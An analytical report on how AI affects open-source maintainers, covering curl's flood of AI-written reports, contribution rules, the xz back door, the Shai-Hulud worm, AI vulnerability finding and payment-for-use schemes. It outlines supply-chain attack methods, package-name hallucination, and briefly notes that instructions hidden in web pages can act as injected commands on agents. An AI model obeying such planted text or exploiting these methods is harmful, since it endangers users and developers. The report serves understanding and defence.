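In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that false reports had practically disappeared since the spring. AI had played a part in all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months. These reports were much too long and often presented an ordinary bug as a vulnerability, but many included a working demonstration of the fault, which used to be hard to produce. Good reports can still take longer to handle than bad ones. A maintainer can dismiss a report about an invented function after a quick search, but has to understand a real fault and work out whether an attacker could use it.

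If each report takes the team three hours of work in total, reports at the September 2025 rate would take about ten hours a week. According to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026, about ten reports arrived each day for several days that month. At that rate, they would take 210 hours a week, or 35 hours for each of the six team members.

Stenberg says the curl team can't ignore reports written with AI, because many describe real faults and some maintainers have contracts to supply customers with secure releases. On 26 October, the project began handling less serious vulnerabilities in public so that more people could help. Stenberg (2026) described all the key maintainers as overloaded when he announced the change in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. The project also limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time after a steep rise in AI-assisted ones.

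Curl has also accepted help from an AI company, by joining a free scanning service run by Anthropic. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs in a single email on 5 November. By his account, the team confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and found that three weren't bugs. The remaining one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 findings pointed to something worth fixing, and many came with a proposed fix. But the email also held about as many reports as curl would receive in three months at its September 2025 rate.

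### Is the same happening elsewhere?

Afroz and colleagues compare the pressure on maintainers to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with requests until it stops responding. They studied more than two million pull requests and issues from 294 popular GitHub projects between 2023 and 2025. They used the first two years to forecast the third and found 6.8% more pull requests in 2025 than expected, or about 520 extra a week. The share that maintainers merged was 1% below the forecast overall, but 18% below it for people who contributed to a project just once, a fall from about half to about two fifths.

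The increase is modest, averaging fewer than two extra pull requests per project per week. About 497 of the 520 extra pull requests came from people who had contributed to the same project more than once. Some projects had a much larger rise. At Kibana, a tool for displaying data, weekly pull requests rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025.

The forecast can't separate AI's effect from that of anything else that changed in 2025, because Afroz and colleagues had no comparison group and couldn't see who used AI. The merge rate might be lower because pull requests got worse or because tired maintainers became stricter. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the number of issues fell 8% below the forecast. Users might have been taking their problems to AI assistants instead, although the number of issues was already changing before 2025.

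An earlier study suggests that experienced developers bear much of the burden. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, examined open-source projects owned by Microsoft after the preview of GitHub Copilot in June 2021. Like Batikas, they compared programming languages that Copilot supported with languages it did not. The least active contributors made 43.5% more code changes and sent 17.7% more pull requests. Core contributors reviewed 6.5% more but made 19% fewer code changes of their own. Submitted code also needed 2.4% more rework before it was accepted.

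Extra reviews alone may not explain the 19% fall. If core contributors had divided their time equally between writing and reviewing, 6.5% more reviewing would have taken only about 6.5% of their writing time. Either each review took longer or something else kept them from writing code. The study predates coding agents. An agent that writes a whole pull request could add more to the reviewer's work, or less if it also tests the code properly.

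The most recent figures come from Liu and colleagues, who used language models, with human checks, to classify 120,918 bug reports in 101 projects between January 2024 and September 2026. The share of reports that involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and undisclosed use would make the true share higher. But the total number stayed roughly stable, unlike at curl.

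Maintainers confirmed AI-involved reports about as often as other reports from the same project and quarter. Among AI-involved reports that received a verdict, the share confirmed rose by almost five percentage points a quarter. However, 52% of all AI-involved reports from 2026 had no clear verdict, up from 43% in 2024.

The effect on workload depended on whether a person or AI found the bug. Reports without known AI involvement led to an average of two maintainer actions in the first month, such as asking for details or testing the fault. When a person found the bug and used AI to investigate or describe it, maintainers took 0.46 more actions than on comparable reports. When AI found the bug, they took 0.93 fewer. Maintainers seem to have ignored many of the AI-discovered reports, fewer than a fifth of which received any reply, so the lower number of actions doesn't necessarily mean that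 AI relieved them of work.

At these rates, AI adds little to the total. Of every 100 reports in the third quarter of 2026, about eight involved AI. Even if people had found all eight of those bugs themselves, the reports would have added only about four actions to the usual 200. One action can take a minute or a whole day, so the hours could have risen faster than the number of actions. The contrast with curl suggests the flood is worst in security reporting, where a maintainer can't safely leave a report unanswered.

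### Rules for AI contributions

Most projects with written rules on AI allow it under conditions. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories and found policies in 245 of them, about one in eight. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Two thirds require substantial human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose their use of AI.

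Projects are stricter about comments and messages. About 28% of the policies forbid AI-written ones, twice as many as allow them. Stenberg also complains about contributors who paste in long AI explanations, and suspects that some don't understand the changes they are proposing.

The most common penalty is closing the pull request with little or no review, and the second most common is banning the user. These penalties save time only if maintainers can quickly recognise careless work. In a survey of 229 open-source practitioners by Afroz and colleagues, the most popular measures were those that needed the fewest resources. While 73% said they were likely to tighten automated checks, only 34% were likely to recruit more people to sort submissions. The rules are also still changing. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted to AI policy and found that projects had created 84 of them in 2026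 and had already revised about half.

### Why ESLint stopped paying contributors

The ESLint team, which maintains a tool that checks JavaScript code for errors, found that it could not enforce one of its own rules. In 2022, the project began setting aside money for outsiders who made meaningful contributions, starting at $1,000 a month and later changing to 10% of the project's income. ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026) lists payments of $7,900 in 2022, $4,500 in 2023, $14,100 in 2024 and $24,680 in 2025. The team considered the increase a success.

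The pool was meant to reward people for taking the time to learn how ESLint worked. When AI-generated pull requests began to arrive in 2025, the team decided they didn't qualify and asked contributors to disclose any use of AI. Some did, and the team tried to identify those who didn't, but this became harder as models improved.

Outsiders then began looking for contributors who used AI. They made accusations in public comments, combed through the monthly payment reports and sent private warnings to Nicholas Zakas, ESLint's creator. The team closed the pool on 13 November 2026, when AI-generated pull requests dominated the project. Zakas wrote that policing the pool had taken the joy out of it, and that the growing expense was not the reason for closing it.

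Paying for any useful change, however it was made, would have rewarded people for sending as many AI-written changes as possible. The team would have avoided the policing but would have had to review all those changes. ESLint's *ai policy* also rules out paying team members for work done mainly by AI.

ESLint itself benefits from AI. On the day it closed the pool, ESLint (2026) released a version that matched files to their settings more than three times faster in a test with Linux-style file paths, thanks to improvements made mainly with AI help. But the pool had also attracted repeat contributors, some of whom joined the team and are still on it, and AI-written pull requests may not replace them.

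### Newcomers nobody sees

Some maintainers start out as users with a problem. In 2017, Neil James reported a bug in WP Document Revisions, a WordPress add-on for managing documents. The add-on's creator, Balter (2026), writes in *AI made open source fun again* that James went on to make more than a thousand contributions and in effect became a co-maintainer. Today, an AI assistant might show someone like James how to work around the bug, and Balter might then never hear about it.

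*What We're No Longer Seeing* (Averick, 2026) reports on interviews at Averick's project, stdlib, which provides JavaScript code for scientific computing. Over seven weeks, the team interviewed more than 100 people in and around the project, who often mentioned that AI was changing how people found projects, got help and contributed. Averick describes how asking a question in public used to be an easy first step into a community, because members noticed the newcomer and the newcomer discovered that there were people to talk to. Users who get their answers privately from an assistant can make progress without meeting anyone.

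The interviews help explain the process but don't show how common it is. Averick gives figures from one company, Grafana Labs. David Allen, its head of developer relations, presented them at a conference in 2026. The number of people entering Grafana's community normally grew by 8% to 18% a quarter, but it fell by 27% in one quarter while the user base was still growing. Visits to its community pages had fallen by about 30%, which the company traced to people asking language models instead. Allen and a colleague argued that AI had exposed weaknesses in communities that were already fragile.

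Measures against careless contributions can also shut out beginners. Mypy, which checks Python code for certain errors, closes pull requests from new contributors if they are mostly AI-generated. PocketBase, a small database system, temporarily accepted pull requests only from existing collaborators. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) reports that GitHub now lets any project set this kind of limit. Meanwhile, on a mailing list studied by Afroz and colleagues, mentors said that people using AI were taking the easy tasks projects set aside for beginners. One mentor had enjoyed reviewing newcomers' mistakes because they showed a real effort to learn, but now felt like an unpaid checker of robots' code.

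Becoming a maintainer takes years, so a project could lose its future maintainers long before anyone notices a shortage. But AI may also bring in people who would never have contributed without it. *From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,240 repositories whose developers had published their conversations with coding assistants. After a project's first recorded use of AI, it tended to have more active contributors and to depend less on a few of them. The study found no general decline in signs of code quality or in the share of pull requests merged.

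Those projects differ greatly from critical infrastructure. They averaged about two contributors each, and many were young. A new project would often gain contributors anyway, and developers who publish their AI conversations are probably unusually enthusiastic about the tools. The study is better evidence that AI can help small projects grow than that large ones will find new maintainers.

### Maintainers with agents of their own

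Balter's add-on also shows how much agents can help a neglected project. More than 2,000 websites use it, including the intranet of Britain's Ministry of Justice. Balter made only seven code changes to it in 2023 and four in 2024, and at one point it went 14 months without a release. In the year to early November 2026, the project recorded 756 changes, more than ever before. Agents working for Balter made 478 of them and James made 138. Balter read every line the agents changed, was not paid for the work, and had no more free time than before.

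Balter argues that volunteers neglect a project when catching up takes more effort than ignoring it. A free hour is of little use if updating old code takes the first two. If an agent does the updating, an hour is enough to review the result and release it. This could matter a great deal for small, embedded libraries with one volunteer and no income. But this is one success story, from someone with long experience of the project, and a count of changes doesn't show how many hours the agents saved.

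Other maintainers are adopting the tools too, though the practice is far from universal. In the projects studied by Liu and colleagues, the share of maintainers' replies that visibly involved AI rose from 0.07% in 2024 to 3.4% in the first nine months of 2026. Maintainers used AI mostly to investigate code and suggest fixes. Five projects accounted for almost two thirds of these replies in 2026, and automated accounts wrote most of the replies overall.

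Balter could choose which jobs to give the agents and stop whenever reviewing became a chore. curl's maintainers also use AI to review code, but they can't control how many strangers run AI on curl and send them the results. An agent can help check a report, but a person still has to take responsibility for the decision. So AI is more likely to relieve a maintainer with a backlog of routine work than one whose project attracts hundreds of security researchers.

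More visitors to curl's documentation would not reduce the number of reports. More money could help if it paid for more people who know the code well enough to judge the reports, but training them takes years. Recognition is harder to replace. A volunteer who mainly enjoyed solving problems may be happier with an agent doing the chores, as Balter is, but one who enjoyed helping people may get fewer requests for help.

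## Does weaker funding make the software supply chain less secure?

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a component they already trust. A company can guard its own servers well and still install an attacker's code with a routine package update. Some people fear that answer engines will make such attacks more common and leave more ordinary faults unrepaired. In this scenario, people stop reading a project's documentation, so its income falls. Its maintainers then spend fewer hours on it, repair faults more slowly and hand over control more readily.

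The first step in that chain applies to Tailwind Labs but not to most critical infrastructure projects, which never earned anything from readers. A shortage of maintainers' time doesn't always limit the work either, as Balter's use of agents on an unpaid WordPress add-on showed.

Losing hours does less harm to a project that had time to spare. Suppose a team can repair ten faults a month and learns of eight. If it loses a fifth of its hours, it can still keep up. If it loses two fifths, it can repair only six a month, and 24 faults will be waiting after a year. But if the number of faults reported doubles to 16 a month, even a team that has lost no hours will have 72 waiting after a year.

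Some evidence suggests that paid maintainers take more care. In Tidelift's 2024 survey, they were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow critical security and maintenance practices. However, Tidelift sold companies assurance that the maintainers it paid followed such practices, so it had an interest in the result. Popular projects may also attract both money and careful people. Comparing the same projects before and after their funding changed would be much more convincing.

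### The xz back door

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that almost every version of Linux includes. Lasse Collin maintained it for well over a decade, mostly alone and without pay. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes. In spring 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to add another maintainer. Collin replied in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that xz was "an unpaid hobby project".

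Jia Tan kept contributing, gained permission to change the code directly and was publishing releases by 2023. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a back door, a hidden way into any machine that ran it under the right conditions. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data, and a script needed to activate it was in the release download but not in the public code history. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads the xz library indirectly, so anyone with the secret key that matched the back door could have run commands on those machines without a password.

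Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on PostgreSQL, discovered the back door by chance. He noticed that remote logins on a test system were taking about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to xz and reported the back door on 29 March 2024. By then the infected versions had reached mainly the experimental and fast-moving editions of Linux, but they would probably have spread within months to the editions that companies run on their servers. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

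Funding might have given Collin time to keep up, or paid for a second maintainer whose identity someone had checked, and the complaints would then have carried less weight. But a paid maintainer may also welcome a helper who does good work for two years. Paying someone to compare each release download with the public code would have been a more direct safeguard.

Answer engines had nothing to do with the xz attack. Collin described his difficulties five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and xz had no paid product for readers to discover. The case is good evidence that an overstretched maintainer is easier to manipulate, but it can't show how often this happens, because other successful attempts may still be undiscovered. AI could reduce the work involved. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust at one project, whereas an attacker with coding agents could send useful changes to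 dozens at once.

### Shai-Hulud and stolen credentials

Shai-Hulud is a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself. *OSS Is Going Just Great*, a timeline of AI's effects on open source, dates its discovery on npm to September 2025. The worm searches a developer's machine for login credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of the packages the developer maintains. When other developers install those versions, the worm steals their credentials and infects any packages they maintain. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 infected packages that month.

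Later versions of the worm are associated with TeamPCP, a criminal group that puts malicious code in open-source tools and extorts the victims. *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the code for a third version appeared online in May 2026. TeamPCP then offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency for the biggest supply-chain attack made with it, and scored entrants by the number of downloads of the packages they compromised. This scoring rewards attacks on popular packages, which coding assistants also tend to suggest.

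Estimates of how many organisations were affected vary. Krebs cites an analysis by the security firm CloudSEK, which found that a single attack in March on LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to AI models, captured secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that Australian authorities put the number compromised in the whole campaign at more than 1,000. CloudSEK and the Australian authorities probably define a victim differently.

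*Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 26 August 2026 Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences. These are allegations, and it is unclear whether the two men ran the original worm. The arrests may not end the attacks, since a Google analyst told Krebs that TeamPCP is a loose community without a single operator.

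Higher pay for maintainers would not have stopped a worm that logs in with valid credentials. In May, TeamPCP claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 code repositories at GitHub, a well-funded company owned by Microsoft, after a GitHub developer installed an infected extension.

Other defences would have done more, such as logins that a fake website can't steal, publishing keys that expire quickly, and a few days' delay before automated systems install a new release. A registry can introduce some of these for everyone who publishes on it, so funding registries may protect more people than dividing the same sum among thousands of maintainers. Extra hours would still help after an infection, when someone has to notice it, withdraw the bad release and replace every stolen key.

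### Finding faults has become cheaper than fixing them

Security researchers record publicly known vulnerabilities in a shared catalogue called CVE. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number added in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that this is more than double the 2025 total, and that attackers exploit about 1.4% of the vulnerabilities, according to the security firm VulnCheck. That share has stayed roughly the same, so attackers would exploit about 1,400 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities added in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those added in 2025.

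Google uses a much narrower count, which has also risen. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two thirds. Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to fast attacks on faults that developers had already patched. Criminals may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the patch fixed. A patch may therefore help attackers target users until they install it, however well funded the maintainer is.

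The gap between finding and fixing vulnerabilities is easiest to see at Anthropic, which has used its Claude models to search for them in open-source software. The table shows its running totals as of 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
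| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Almost two thirds of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside firm's review, so some may be false.

VulnCheck reached a harsher verdict from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Its review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 217 findings marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not yet marked as fixed. On those figures, about 4% of the findings sent to maintainers have been marked as fixed.

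Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of numbers. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported fault for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while VulnCheck's 217 includes only findings labelled "fixed" in the ledger. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, because a fix protects users however the ledger labels it. By that measure, the share repaired is about 12%. Both companies have an interest in the argument, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models.

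Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that, as of May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches, or 6%. The share patched has since doubled, but the number reported but not patched has tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, because maintainers received roughly 650 reports a month and released about 100 fixes.

Not all of the 4,458 are urgent or real. Many are recent, and good patches take time. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers put only 51.3% in those categories.

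After a friendly researcher finds a fault, the danger is that someone else will find it too, which AI makes more likely. Of the 7,349 findings in the ledger, 1,654 were duplicates. Some may duplicate each other, but VulnCheck expects more duplicates the longer findings wait, because other people find and fix the same faults first. Attackers with similar tools could also find these faults, though they seem to have used few so far. VulnCheck knows of two attacks among 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and in July it put the exploited share of all AI-discovered vulnerabilities at about 1% (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

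More money would not quickly fix the shortage of people who can check vulnerability findings. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described human capacity to do this as the limiting factor. The company had by then reviewed about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates. If Anthropic can't get enough competent reviewers, a library with one volunteer is unlikely to get them with a small grant. The shortage would exist even if documentation traffic had never fallen, as curl's overloaded team shows.

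### The PHP emergency

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released urgent fixes for two faults that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. One of the faults had been known since 2024, so the case is a rare chance to see why a fix took so long.

Public money helped to uncover it. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency had paid for a security audit of PHP, and a developer noticed the first signs of it while fixing a different problem that the auditors had reported. The audit covered only selected parts of the code because its budget was tight, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025).

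The security team then struggled to choose a fix. One option would have broken existing programs, another would have made it easier to crash a server, and a third required changes to thousands of third-party extensions (Constantin, *A structural failure*, 2026). The team worked by consensus, nobody had yet found a way to exploit the flaw, and the work stopped and restarted for months.

On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif, whose researchers used AI, reported a working attack on PHP. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. The repair became the top priority, and the fixes came out ten weeks later, a day ahead of schedule because information had leaked. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the faults four days before the release. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough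 week for security* that there had been no mass attacks by the end of October, though many servers were still unpatched.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure" and attributes it to how the team made decisions and its lack of resources. The Foundation, which pays people to work on PHP, had one full-time employee (its executive director) and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. The Foundation says several people could not have worked on the repair full time without its funding.

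That is the most direct evidence here that staffing affects repair time, but it is hard to say how much faster a better-funded project would have been. The working attack made the fault more urgent than it had been in 2024, and the Foundation had also added security staff by then, after winning a grant it announced in May. Part of the remedy, the security team's move from consensus to majority decisions, costs nothing. The Foundation also has a reason to stress the shortage, because it is asking its corporate users for more money.

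The Foundation relies on sponsorship and grants and was already short of people in 2024, so these problems did not begin with a loss of readers. AI did add to its work. Between 1 July and mid-October, the security team published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 other reports that were invalid, repeated or impossible to reproduce.

### When assistants choose the package

A developer who picks a package by hand will often check its page for the date of the last release. A coding agent may skip that step and install a package that nobody maintains any more, or try to install one that has never existed.

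Abandoned packages are a risk because nobody fixes the faults found in them, and a package with no reported faults may simply never have been checked. Snyk's *The 89% Problem* (2026) classes 89.5% of open-source packages, about 6.3 million, as dormant and warns that AI assistants are bringing them back into use. Snyk sells tools that check the health of packages, so it benefits from the alarm. The bigger problem is that the 89.5% figure does not measure how often assistants recommend dormant packages. For that, Snyk offers one anecdote, in which an assistant suggested gorilla/sessions, a Go package that Snyk describes as archived.

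The gorilla/sessions example shows a different problem from the one Snyk describes. Developers used the package widely for years, whereas most of the 6.3 million are forgotten experiments. The preference for popular packages that Batikas found also makes a flood of obscure ones less likely. The more plausible danger is that a model learns to recommend a package while it is popular and keeps recommending it after the maintainer has left.

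Lost income could weaken security if it leads maintainers to give up well-known packages. The old tutorials and code examples stay in the training data, so people might go on installing an abandoned package through their AI assistants for years without seeing the notice on its page that it is no longer maintained. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

The risk from invented packages is better documented. Language models sometimes produce a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who anticipates the name can register it and publish malicious code under it, a practice known as slopsquatting. Checking that the package exists doesn't protect users once an attacker has registered it.

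How often AI models name packages that don't exist depends on the model and the task. Park's *Slopsquatting* cites an earlier study of 576,000 code samples from 16 models. About 5% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The study collected more than 205,000 different invented names.

Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, also tested newer systems in mid-2025. Park gave each of eleven models 100 web-programming tasks that called for the latest Python libraries. Most answers contained no invented names, but tasks that combined several new libraries sometimes produced two to four. Park then gave the ten worst tasks to coding agents, which invented names at roughly half the rate. An agent that looked packages up online as it worked did even better, but still occasionally made mistakes.

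Because Park chose the hardest tasks for the agents, the results don't show how often agents invent package names in everyday work. Trend Micro also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells security products. All of the models tested are now well out of date. Current agents probably invent fewer names, but agents install so many packages that even a very low rate could make an attack worthwhile.

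*OSS Is Going Just Great* lists 128 such packages on npm that were downloaded 121,539 times between July 2025 and January 2026, an average of about 950 each. Some of those downloads probably came from automated scanners, and the total doesn't measure how many machines were harmed. Paying maintainers can't reduce this risk, because an invented package has no genuine maintainer, but those who run the registries and build the agents can. PyPI, for example, began checking new project names for deceptive similarities to other names in October 2025.

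### Why nobody has traced a breach to lost readers

No study so far connects a breach to a fall in documentation traffic, and any connection would be hard to detect. Projects rarely publish their income or how many people visit their sites, and volunteers seldom record their hours. Breach reports explain which fault or stolen key let the attacker in, but they don't usually cover whether the maintainer had cut back on maintenance two years earlier because a template business had failed.

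The delay may also be long. The PHP faults were in the code for more than a decade before anyone exploited them, so a mistake that a tired maintainer missed in 2025 might not surface until the 2030s. AI has also changed the number of reports and the speed of attacks for every project. If repairs slow down at a project that lost its readers, the increase in reports could be the reason, rather than weaker funding.

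A useful study would compare projects that earned money from their documentation with equally popular ones whose maintainers draw a salary. It would measure how long each group took to release a fix after a private vulnerability report, before and after 2022, for vulnerabilities of similar severity. Tailwind CSS would be an obvious candidate because the date of its layoffs is known and its releases are public, but one framework would not be enough.

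The xz and PHP cases show that having too few people with too little time can help an attacker or delay an important fix. Answer engines could plausibly cause the same problem at a widely used project whose income depended on its readers. But the projects whose failure would do the most damage mostly had no such income, and they are already short of people.

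## Could attribution and payment for use restore the income?

AI assistants still use a project's documentation and code when their users no longer visit the project's pages, and several proposals would help projects earn something from that use. AI systems could credit and link to the projects an answer draws on. AI companies could pay for each page their systems fetch or, in a newer version, for each answer that uses the page. Or they could share subscription revenue among the packages their agents use.

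| Proposal | Who measures use | Who pays | Who receives | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and links | The AI company, which chooses what to credit | Nobody, unless a reader clicks and buys | The credited site | Common in chat assistants |
| Payment per fetch | The site's network provider | The AI company or the agent's owner | The site's owner | In beta |
| Payment per answer | The AI company | The AI company | The site's owner | In beta, with a few early deals |
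| Shared subscriptions | The AI company, ideally with an auditor | The AI company | Maintainers | Only proposed |

### Credit and links

Attribution earns a template seller money only if people follow the link, and they seldom do. PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations* summarises a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and on 15% when it didn't. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of the visits where one appeared.

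At those rates, 1,000 searches about a framework would produce 150 clicks without summaries and about 90 with them, including 10 on links in the summary. To make up the difference, people would have to click the summary's links seven times as often.

Google called the study's method "flawed" and its set of searches "skewed", but later estimates are no more encouraging. Ahrefs, which sells search data, associated summaries with a 34.5% fall in clicks on the top result in April 2025 and a 58% fall in February 2026. None of these studies is specifically about programmers, who may have more reason than most people to check a source.

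A link is even less useful when a coding agent does the work, because someone who asked it to build a web page and got one has little reason to read the manual. A project could instead put a line about its paid product or its sponsors in the text that agents fetch, and hope they pass it on to the user. Whitacre (2026) writes in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money* that "you can't upsell agents in the docs." An agent picks out what the task requires, which rarely includes an advertisement. AI companies also train agents to distrust instructions in web pages, because attackers hide commands there, and an agent may treat "tell the user about our premium plan" as one of those commands.

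No project seems to have published results from trying this. The closest thing in wide use is npm's funding link, which maintainers can add to a package's description. After an installation, npm prints the number of packages whose maintainers are seeking funding, but someone using an agent may miss this notice, just as they may miss the sponsor line proposed for Django. It would cost an AI company almost nothing to have its agent repeat the notice at the end of a job, but the notice would only be a request for a donation.

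Credit might do more for maintainers who want recognition than for those who need sales. An agent could list the packages it had used so that the user would learn their names. But few people would read past the first ten, so most would miss a compression library listed further down.

Some maintainers might value information about users' questions more than a link. Conroy's *Making AI search smarter* describes an experiment in which sites that join a scheme run by the AI search company Ceramic.ai can see which queries led to their pages and which passage appeared in the results. A maintainer could use this information to find out what confuses people, now that so few ask in public.

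### Charging for each fetch

Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of all websites, began testing a service called Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. A site's owner sets one price per request and decides whether each AI crawler gets free access, must pay or is blocked. According to Cloudflare, a crawler that must pay receives the page if its request includes an agreement to pay. Otherwise, it receives the price and the web's rarely used error code 402, "Payment Required". Cloudflare handles the billing.

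A newer system, x402, lets an agent pay a site where it has no account. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, 2026) describes the steps. The agent asks for a page, and the server replies with the price, the currency it accepts and where to send the money. The agent pays, usually in a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency tied to an ordinary currency), and repeats the request with proof of payment. A third party checks the proof, and the server sends the page. The payment can be a fraction of a cent, too small for a card.

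Cloudflare's service for charging this way entered a closed beta on 30 September 2026. The early sellers named in Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) include Ceramic.ai and Stocktwits, a social network for investors. They charge for data and tools, not for open-source manuals.

Site owners can also publish their terms in a form that programs can read. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is an open standard for this, and its first full version came out in December 2025 (Creative Commons, *Integrating Choices in Open Standards*, 2025). One sample licence from RSL Standard requires payment for each crawl, and another allows free reuse in return for visible credit and a working link. An RSL file only states the terms, so a site still needs something like Cloudflare's network to block crawlers that ignore them.

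A small charge per fetch could replace the lost advertising income. In the earlier example, a documentation site lost $210 a month when 70,000 page views moved to AI assistants. If an agent fetches one page where a person would have opened three, those views become about 23,300 fetches, which would bring in $233 at one cent each. The difficulty is collecting the charge, since the site would receive only $23 if nine fetches in ten avoided it.

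An agent can easily avoid a charge for reading documentation on a project's website. Open-source projects commonly keep their documentation's source files in a public repository, under a licence that allows copying. The agent can read them there, on a mirror, or in the installed package.

A model may be able to answer without retrieving the page. Plagiarism Today's *Cloudflare Launches Tool to Monetize AI Crawlers* (2025) supports charging but describes it as coming too late, because AI systems have probably already taken in anything that was ever public. New releases need new documentation, which a project could charge for, but the free copies are updated with each release too.

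News publishers have a milder form of this problem. *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports the complaint that companies can use free credits on scraping services to get articles much faster than they can negotiate a licence. A publisher can at least object that it never gave permission, whereas a project with openly licensed documentation usually has.

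Charging could also drive away users. An agent that has to pay to read about one framework may choose another whose manual is free, and most maintainers want their projects to be chosen. Deeply embedded infrastructure would earn very little. A compression library whose pages are fetched 200 times a month would earn $2 a month at a cent per fetch. At the same rate, Tailwind Labs would have needed 200 million paid fetches a year to match the $2 million in annual sales it had reached by 2020.

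### Paying when an answer uses the page

Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because an AI company might fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. More than half the traffic from well-behaved crawlers goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Cloudflare has therefore started replacing Pay Per Crawl with Pay Per Use. According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publisher.

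This comes closer to paying for value, but it relies on AI companies to report their own usage. A site can count fetches on its own server, but only the AI company can see which pages contributed to an answer. SPUR, a coalition of publishers, released a standard in October for tracking how AI systems retrieve, use and cite content. The standard would make reports easier to compare, though someone would still have to check that they were complete.

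The Internet Licensing Collective, the new name of the organisation behind RSL, is the closest thing to a revenue-sharing scheme in operation. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Yahoo pays the collective a blanket fee for content used in Scout, its AI search engine. The fee rises with revenue, so a new company with few customers can afford to join. According to an extract that Deck (2026) published under the same title, publishers' shares depend on how much of their content an answer uses and whether it credits them. A publisher may earn less when an AI checks a fact against its page than when the AI displays the page.

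The collective accepts publishers of all sizes, so a documentation site might be able to join. But Yahoo's fee covers answers in a search engine, not a coding agent that installs a package or writes code from what the model learned in training. Much of the use of open-source software through AI happens in those two ways.

The experience of large publishers also suggests keeping hopes modest. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but they call licensing "largely bespoke" and think it unlikely to replace all the income publishers have lost. Their doubts carry more weight because all three write for Cloudflare, which has good reason to be optimistic about this market.

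### Sharing subscriptions among packages

Koren and colleagues propose a "Spotify for open source", in which AI companies would pay maintainers a share of subscription revenue based on how much the companies' agents used each package. They argue that the companies already have most of the data, since coding assistants can identify the packages they import. Collecting audited usage counts would cost little compared with running the models.

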